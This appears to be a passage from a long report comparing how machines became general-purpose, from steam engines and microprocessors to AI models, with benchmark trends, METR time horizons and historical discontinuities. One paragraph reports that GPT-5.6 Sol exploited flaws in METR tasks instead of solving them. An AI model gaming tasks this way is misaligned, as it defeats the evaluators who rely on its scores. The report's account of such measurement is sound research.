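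It is less clear that computing as a whole has become more specialised. GPUs were taking on new kinds of work as improvements in CPUs slowed. So part of the shift Thompson and Spanuth describe is from one programmable chip to another, and GPU sales can pay for GPU improvements just as CPU sales once did for CPUs. They acknowledge that GPUs helped a broad range of users, but expect later chips to be narrower.

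### The hardware lottery

Specialised chips may also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Sara Hooker calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better.

Neural networks are the main example in *The Hardware Lottery*. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs were badly suited to multiplying matrices. Deep networks became widely accepted only after researchers began training them on GPUs. Hooker argues that earlier attempts at specialised chips failed because they had no consumer market, whereas GPUs had millions of gamers as customers.

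Hardware was probably not the only obstacle. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the revival of neural networks to large data sets as well as computing power. They also report that in 1995 speech researchers began using 25 workstations with a custom chip. These ran neural networks 25 times as fast as an ordinary workstation, but deep networks took many more years to catch on.

Hooker worries that today's AI chips make unusual ideas more expensive to test. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so designers concentrate on methods they expect to last. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard described the difficulty of training capsule networks on specialised hardware. These networks, a new design for recognising images, use operations that standard neural networks do not. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether any particular idea would have succeeded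 on different hardware.

### One kind of arithmetic, many tasks

An AI chip is specialised in its arithmetic more than in the tasks people use it for, so calling it special-purpose can be misleading. Jouppi and colleagues make this point about the TPU, which Google could use for speech, vision, translation and search ranking. One of their six test networks came from AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go. Google's staff could change the task without changing the chip, by loading different weights and a short program.

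The TPU resembles a rotary steam engine, which supplied turning force to whatever machinery its owner connected. An AI chip supplies matrix multiplication, and it can be used for another task whenever someone finds a way to do that task with a neural network. Chatbots, for example, use a type of network that researchers introduced in 2017, after Google had installed the first TPUs. Later TPUs could run it efficiently because it also consists mostly of matrix multiplication.

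The TPU is also nearly the reverse of Zuse's Z3, which was universal in principle but had few practical uses. The first TPU could not fetch its own instructions. A host server with an ordinary CPU sent them and ran the rest of each application, which could be thousands or millions of lines of code. The TPU could be used for many tasks, but it ran only the parts that programmers could express as a neural network.

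## Artificial intelligence, from single-task systems to general models

An AI chip can switch tasks by loading different weights, but until about 2019 developers usually had to train a separate set of weights for each task. A general model uses one set of weights for many tasks, so the same model can translate a letter, summarise it and correct a computer program.

### How much work a new task took

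Early AI programs needed expert labour for every new subject. The expert systems of the mid-1960s to late 1980s applied IF/THEN rules that engineers wrote after questioning specialists. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field, gives the example of Mycin, which diagnosed only blood diseases. Collecting rules could take years or even decades, and rules for diagnosing blood diseases could not be reused for tax planning.

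Machine learning, which became dominant in the 1990s, replaced the rules with examples. People still had to label the examples and describe them in terms the program could use. For instance, they had to turn a hospital scan into a list of features such as "large spots on the liver". Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, removed the need for these descriptions because the networks could work from the raw image.

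Researchers next reduced the work of designing a system for each task. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) at DeepMind used the same design and settings to train networks to play 49 games for the Atari VCS. Each network received only the screen's pixels and the score. The networks reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games. But the researchers trained a new network for each game, on about 38 days' worth of play, so a network that had learned Pong could not play Space Invaders.

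DeepMind's AlphaZero worked the same way with chess, shogi and Go. The researchers supplied the rules, and the program learned by playing against itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours, with 5,000 TPUs generating the practice games. People no longer had to supply any strategy for a new game, but each trained network still played only one game.

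Language offered a way to avoid training a separate system for each task, since people can describe nearly any task in words. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages. It then did some tasks without being trained for them. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, because people on the web often write a summary after those letters. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

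GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it new tasks by putting a few worked examples before the question, without changing the model's weights. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per test. BERT, a much smaller model that researchers had trained further on each test separately, scored 69.0. The best specialised systems scored 89.0, about 17 points more than GPT-3, but a user could set up a new task for GPT-3 in minutes.

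GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote good answers and ranked the model's own attempts. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, built by similar methods, in November 2022. Its users could make requests in ordinary language without giving examples.

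The reasoning models that followed did some of the planning, so users no longer had to divide a hard problem into steps themselves. OpenAI trained o1, which it previewed in September 2024, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and also to write and run programs. On Codeforces, a programming contest website, o1 reached a rating of 1673, compared with 808 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

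Most of the work moved from individual tasks to training the model, which companies pay for once, spreading the cost over every use. Adding a new task is then cheap if the model can already do it, but expensive if the company has to train it again.

### A contest-tuned system against its successor

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether a specialised system would beat a general one at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It compares o1-ioi, a version of o1 prepared for the 2024 contest, with o3, the general model that followed o1.

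The specialised system, o1-ioi, had extra training on programming and used a procedure that people designed for this contest. IOI problems come in separately scored parts, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. For each part, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote random test inputs, and software grouped the candidates that gave the same outputs. A scoring formula that the researchers had tuned on earlier contests then ranked the groups and determined which programs to submit.

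The researchers used almost none of this for o3. They gave it each problem whole, sampled 1,024 answers, and submitted the 50 on which it had done the most computation. The model had developed its own checking method during training. For some problems, it wrote a slow but simple program as well as a fast one and compared their outputs on small cases.

| System at IOI 2024 | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
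|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, submissions chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, with its selection procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, without the selection procedure | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. On Codeforces, specialisation raised o1's rating from 1673 to 2214, and o3 reached 2724.

This was not a controlled test of generality, because OpenAI had trained o3 with far more computing power than o1 and on newer data. It also ran o3 on the 2024 problems after the event, while o1-ioi had competed live. The result shows that a better general model could overtake a specialised version of its predecessor. Specialisation still helped o1, raising its rating by more than 500 points.

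Specialisation proved useful again in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes how Nvidia's researchers trained two of the company's general models on 22,000 contest problems. Their system attempted the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics while the contest was running. It was not an official entrant, but it had the same limits on time and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best student.

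Much of that score came from repeated attempts. For each problem, the system wrote 1,800 programs over five rounds, submitted ten per round, and used the scores to guide the next attempts. It ran on up to 760 Nvidia GPUs. With a single attempt at each problem of the 2025 contest, the larger tuned model got 50.7% of the points, only five percentage points more than before its contest training. GLM-5.2, an untuned general model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got 66.0%. For the live contest, Ficek and colleagues retrained their model on GLM-5.2's worked solutions, which raised its single-attempt score to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's.

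Specialisation improved the smaller model more, raising its score from 21.7% to 48.5%. The smaller model then beat the untuned larger one, which scored 45.5%, while using about 3 billion weights at a time to the larger model's 55 billion. A company that needs a model only to write contest programs could therefore run a much cheaper one. The same trade-off determined whether calculators used custom or programmable chips.

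### Mathematics, from the Olympiad to open problems

The AI systems used on International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems went from specialised to general in a year. In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried two special-purpose systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's six problems. People first translated the problems into formal languages in which a computer can check proofs. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

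In 2025, general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that both scored 35. Google had partly specialized its model by giving it extra training in mathematical reasoning and some general hints on IMO problems.

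Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 students matched them, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and Xiaohongshu said the rules barred human help. Deedy Das, an investor, then tried the problems on four more systems, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, which specialises in mathematics. He reported that each scored the maximum 42 points. The contest can no longer separate specialist systems from general ones, because both have reached the maximum.

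Research problems have no maximum score. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's general model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, and the proof also depended on Lean, a special-purpose program that checks each logical step. AlphaProof had used Lean too, but DeepMind built AlphaProof only to write such proofs, while people also use Claude for correspondence and office work.

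Old ciphers are a better test of how easily a system switches tasks, since each one is a small problem that would hardly justify its own software. The wartime Colossus could attack only one kind of cipher. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that an engineer, Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that people using AI had broken most of the list within weeks.

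### Where specialised systems still lead

Specialised systems persist most in work that does not consist of text or code. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings, but that self-driving cars are in mass use and have promising early safety records. A driving system must react to data from cameras and other sensors within a fraction of a second, and its makers can train it on an enormous amount of recorded driving.

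Science has similar cases. Biologists predict the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained for that purpose. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing forecasts from a network trained on weather records. These systems work from measurements that rarely appear in ordinary text, and they produce answers quickly and cheaply.

Chess engines were still far stronger than general models in August 2025, when o3 won a chess tournament for general models. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, judged o3 to be about as strong as a club player, while engines had been beating world champions for decades. General models have improved greatly since then. They can also run a chess engine as a tool, so that the user works with one general system while the special-purpose program still chooses the moves.

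General models also fall short of people in ways that do not belong on this list, because no specialised system does better. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, introduced a test based on a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that models struggled to improve by playing it repeatedly. Later that year the group gave six models real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

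### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers have disagreed about whether general models gain abilities gradually. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 got almost no sums of three-digit numbers right until they reached 13 billion weights, and then accuracy rose steeply. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, testing current models gives little warning of what future models will be able to do.

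Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) blamed the scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then:

*chance of a fully correct answer = p¹⁰*

| Accuracy per symbol | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
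| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model can improve steadily from 50% to 80% accuracy on each part of an answer and still seem to have learned almost nothing. The last few points then seem to bring a sudden jump in ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits were wrong, the sudden rise became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

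This explains many of the sharp curves, but they still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with only eight of its ten digits right, so usefulness can jump while the underlying skill improves steadily. The finer score helps forecasters only if they know beforehand which skill to measure.

Scoring does not explain every case either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. But an ability that appears quickly can still be predictable. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about 100 public models to show that several supposedly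 emergent abilities followed an S-shaped curve, which could be forecast from the results of weaker models.

### One general ability, or many

Those forecasts worked because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ruan and colleagues found that a single underlying factor captured about 80% of the variation in models' scores. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, put the figure at 85% across more than 1,200 models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied only 29 models and found three factors instead of one, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

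A common factor in the scores does not prove that models have a single general ability. Companies that spend more on training usually add more text, code and mathematics at once, so scores would rise together even if the skills were unrelated. Many public models are also slightly altered copies of one another, so a sample of 1,200 models is less informative than its size suggests.

A common factor is still useful for measurement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, and Epoch AI requires at least four scores per model. It puts all the models on one scale, even if they took different tests. The group's method for a related index of mathematics shows how this can work:

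*chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))*

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When a model's ability rises from one unit below the question's difficulty to one unit above, its chance of answering correctly rises from 27% to 73% if *a* is 1, and from 5% to 95% if *a* is 3. Steady progress in *θ* can therefore look gradual on one test and abrupt on another.

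The scores also show how uneven general models remain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra the highest overall index, at 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Which model is "more general" depends on how many benchmarks of each kind go into the average.

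### How steady progress has been

The longest series of measurements for general models comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. METR then fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour "time horizon" would succeed on half of the tasks that take people two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

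METR originally estimated a time horizon of about 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019), about half a minute for GPT-3.5 (2022), and about five minutes for GPT-4 (2023). METR (2026) calculates that the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period, and every 131 days from 2023 on. At the slower rate, the tenfold gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken about 1.8 years, but it took one. By AI Impacts' formula, GPT-4 was less than a year ahead of trend.

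Even that lead may be too large. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time people take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model that can do the shorter ones can soon do the longer ones, so a small improvement greatly lengthens its time horizon. GPT-4's horizon of five minutes falls within this range. A tenfold gain from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder to achieve.

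The estimates became less certain as fewer tasks remained that were hard for the models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts a January prediction that the best time horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That would place the model only three months ahead of the recent trend, but the range of uncertainty ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and at 66 hours the model would have been a little over a year ahead.

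How testers score cheating can matter more than any of this. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in a task instead of solving it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the horizon as 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The difference equals about 20 months of progress at the recent rate.

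Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the series in November with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up when reasoning models arrived. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked their predictions against later models. On three of four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast.

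In Epoch AI's later figures, the best models gained about 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year afterwards. When o1 appeared in September 2024, the new trend started 4.7 points above the old one, or roughly nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The faster growth soon mattered more than the initial jump. By June 2026 the leading model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 162, about three years ahead of the old trend.

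Both figures are well below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts calls a substantial discontinuity, but that threshold suits slower technologies. Ten years at the old rate would be 64 points, nearly the whole gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, and Claude Fable 5. The index also starts in 2023, when general models already existed, so it can show how evenly they improved but not how abruptly AI became general.

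The leading score also rose unevenly. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, almost a year later, scored 126.5. Greenblatt had thought very fast progress was possible in 2025 because companies were greatly expanding their training. In August 2025, he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had probably sped up somewhat, without any very large jumps.

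Progress may have accelerated further since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. However, Epoch AI's public scores also suggest an acceleration. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026.

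Nearly all these measures favour work that a computer can mark. Companies train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in mathematics and programming. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration was a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The group suggests that companies had not trained their models for these conditions, though it also had little data from before reasoning models.

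METR's November update included work that needs judgment, such as designing new tests for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed tests useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. Generality has probably grown more slowly in this kind of work, but no record is yet long enough to measure the trend.

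### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

General models spread quickly among individuals. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion weekly users for all its products in September 2026. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than 1 billion in the year to October 2026, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). These totals overlap because many people use both companies' products, and someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who uses a model all day.

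Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary with the question asked. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services, and the share that did rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* found that 88% of organisations used AI regularly in at least one part of the business, but nearly two-thirds had not begun to extend it across the company. The Census Bureau's sample includes many very small firms, and its question excludes uses such as an employee editing an email with a chatbot.

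People use general models for a wide range of tasks, but a few kinds dominate. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a large sample of messages from personal accounts. Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical advice, looking things up or writing. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages.

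## How abrupt the transitions were, compared

In most of the seven cases, general-purpose machines took a few years to expand what people could do and then decades to replace older devices. In the table, "older devices" means whatever did the work before, which for tractors was mostly horses.

| Machine | First special-purpose device | First general-purpose one | Older devices mostly displaced | What jumped | What did not | Cost of generality |
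|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Savery's mine pump, 1698 | Rotary engines, 1780–83 | Between 1830 and 1870 (waterwheels) | Range of trades buying engines | Total horsepower | Dearer power than a good waterwheel's |
| Electric motor | None | Davenport's motor, 1837; affordable from the 1880s | About 1919 (steam and water drive) | Factory output per hour, over the 1920s | Motors' share of factory power | A shared home motor ran one appliance at a time |
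| Farm tractor | Steam tractors, 1870s | Farmall, 1925 | 1940s (horses) | Share of row-crop work one tractor could do | Share of farms with a tractor | Higher development cost |
| Computer | Hollerith's tabulator, 1890 | ENIAC, 1945; quick to reprogram from 1948 | 1960s and 1970s | Computing power; time to change programs | Use in offices | Additions six times slower after ENIAC's conversion |
| Microprocessor | Fixed calculator circuits, 1960s | Intel 4004, 1971 | About 1978 in home video games; never in some high-volume products | Ease of designing a new product | Transistors per chip | Ten chips in a calculator, where a fixed design could use one |
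| Graphics chip | GeForce 256, 1999 | GeForce 8800 with CUDA, 2006–07 | Fixed stages by about 2006; ordinary processors remain | Ease of running other work | The underlying processors | About 13 times slower than Google's TPU on neural networks |
| AI | Expert systems, mid-1960s | GPT-3, 2020 | Incomplete in 2026 | Ease of setting up a new task | Scores on broad tests | 17 points behind the best specialised systems on SuperGLUE in 2020 |

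Most of the jumps were in the range of tasks a machine could do or in the effort needed to switch it between tasks. Adoption usually lagged, although hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT within three years of its release. The electric motor was an exception because it could drive many kinds of machine from the start, but its adoption depended on cheap electricity, which came later.

Computing power in the 1940s is the only entry measured to have jumped more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. Most of that jump came from vacuum tubes rather than from the machines being general-purpose.

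Replacement seems to have sped up over time. Replacing waterwheels took at least half a century, steam and water drive in American factories about 35 years, horses some 20 years, and Pong-type consoles seven. Much of this reflects how long the older equipment lasted, since a mill owner had to write off a building and a river site, while a family had only a toy to replace. Tabulators don't fit the sequence, because IBM was still selling one 28 years after ENIAC's conversion. Makers can also switch well before owners do. According to Gross's figures, general-purpose tractors dominated production by the mid-1930s, when most farms still had horses.

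Computing also added more to productivity growth than steam had. In Crafts's comparison, computing and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–90, while steam added 0.38 at its peak in Britain. Part of the difference comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts puts that effect at a little under 0.2 points, so computing's contribution would still be larger without it.

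### Jumps in 38 technological trends

Seven cases are too few to show how common jumps are, and these machines are famous because they turned out to matter. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports a much broader search, in which AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. The group found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
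|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
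| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one jump of this kind. The researchers had picked trends that looked promising, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had about one jump per thousand years, which would give it a 5% chance of a jump in any fifty-year period. But these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in the average trend.

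Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the same research as evidence that such jumps are rare when many people are working to improve the thing being measured. Its explanation is that large research efforts split into many smaller problems. If success depends on solving all of them, the unsolved ones limit overall progress, and if one solution can substitute for another, lucky breaks tend to average out.

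The number of jumps varied greatly with the kind of measure. Sixteen of the trends were for product features that are good to have but not the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the others. A few trends account for many of these jumps, and the tonnage of British warships alone had eleven.

None of the 38 trends measured generality, meaning how many different tasks a machine could do. They measured things like speed, size, temperature and price. Of the seven cases, only AI appears among the trends, through chess ratings and image recognition errors. Each of these measures a single task, and neither jumped by ten years. The 32% is therefore only indirect evidence about how machines become general. Generality is arguably a product feature, because a corn farmer cared about it only as a way to get weeded corn.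 If so, jumps in generality should be more common than jumps in value for money. The seven cases roughly fit that prediction, but nobody has tested it on a proper sample.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of growth. The growth rate changed sharply in fifteen trends, and in fourteen of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

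Two of the seven cases, the computers of the 1940s and AI's reasoning models, look similar. Each brought a jump, followed by growth that stayed faster than before. British steam power shows no comparable change when rotary engines appeared.

Measuring every jump in years of progress at the earlier rate makes the comparison less fair than it looks, because the same number of years represents a larger gain when a technology is improving faster. Steam horsepower doubled about every 14 years in the late eighteenth century, so a ten-year jump would have been a 64% increase. METR's time horizon for AI has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a ten-year jump would be an increase of about 250 million times.

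### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He read briefly about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, including one of the 13 possible ones. That is 24% of his sample, compared with 32% for AI Impacts, but it implies a higher rate for technology in general because his sample was not chosen for its jumps.

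The two counts differ partly because Sempere relied on judgment where AI Impacts required a measured break from a clear trend. Sempere counted Gutenberg's printing press as a big jump. AI Impacts did not count the steep fall in book prices that followed it, because prices had fallen about as steeply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. Sempere also counted the transistor, because one type, invented in 1959, made integrated circuits possible. In a later online discussion, a critic pointed out that Nordhaus's data show almost no change in the pace of computing when that type was invented.

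A whole technology also has more chances to jump than a single trend does, because it covers several trends. For example, a jump in speed, range, altitude or cost could put aviation on Sempere's list.

The samples overlapped on eight technologies, and AI Impacts had found large, clear jumps in three of them. Sempere guessed that about a third of his 12 would pass AI Impacts' test, which would leave four out of 50. He rounded this to a 10% chance that a technology has a large, clear jump at some point in its history. His list included only one of the seven cases, the steam engine, and he gave it a "maybe".

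Another critic objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archival work one can find a measure on which almost any change looks continuous. He thought it better to ask whether the change was abrupt for people outside the field. The answer depends on the group. Horse breeders had cut back sharply before the Farmall was widely on sale, while the word-processor maker Wang kept growing for years after the personal computer appeared and then collapsed.

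### How steady progress can produce a jump

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, Grace calculates, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years aircraft became faster without affecting the record:

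*record speed = ship speed, until aircraft range reaches 1,600 miles; then the higher of ship speed and aircraft speed*

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* counts this as 351 years of progress at once. Yet aircraft had not suddenly become faster. Their official speed records rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year and had no jump equal to ten years of progress until 1956, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. If the Atlantic had been narrower, aircraft could have crossed it sooner, when their lead over ships was smaller, and the jump would have been smaller.

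Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern. An unpowered missile needs a speed of around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone comparing the trends for rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted this jump.

All-or-nothing scoring can make an AI model's progress look abrupt in a similar way. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass-or-fail result can jump even when the underlying score changes in arbitrarily small steps. The jump in Atlantic flight also depended on aircraft speed continuing to grow while limited range kept those gains out of the record.

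### Which machines crossed a threshold

People who buy general-purpose machines face a threshold of their own. One machine is a better buy than several special-purpose ones if:

*its price + its cost of generality + the cost of switching < total cost of the machines it replaces*

If the left side falls a little every year, a buyer may wait a long time and then replace everything at once. Corn farmers were in roughly this position. Gunlogson's 1922 study, quoted by Gross, called a tractor "not justifiable on the basis of economy" on a farm that would still need nearly all its horses.

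Buyers had very different thresholds for switching to a new machine, whereas every aeroplane needed the same range to cross the Atlantic. A mill on a good river or an office with trained typists had reasons to wait, so thousands of sudden decisions could add up to gradual adoption. According to *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power*, a steam horsepower cost about £24 to £25 a year with engines of Boulton and Watt's type, and a little under £15 with the best compound engines of the 1840s. Each reduction led some mills to switch to steam, while others kept their waterwheels. Crafts reports that in the United States, steam became the cheaper choice for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s, and it overtook water power in the 1860s.

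Old and new machines could also work side by side. Olmstead's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* describes a "long intermediate stage" when farms used both horses and tractors. A tractor was useful even if it could do only half the field work, but an aeroplane was no use for crossing the Atlantic until it could fly the whole way.

The microprocessor is probably the closest match to transatlantic flight. Chipmakers had been putting more transistors on each chip for years, but they could not sell a single-chip processor until a complete processor fit. Intel managed that in 1971 by making the processor very simple. The computer is also a fairly good match. Vacuum tubes made arithmetic fast in 1945, but scientists with many short problems gained much less from that speed until they could change programs quickly.

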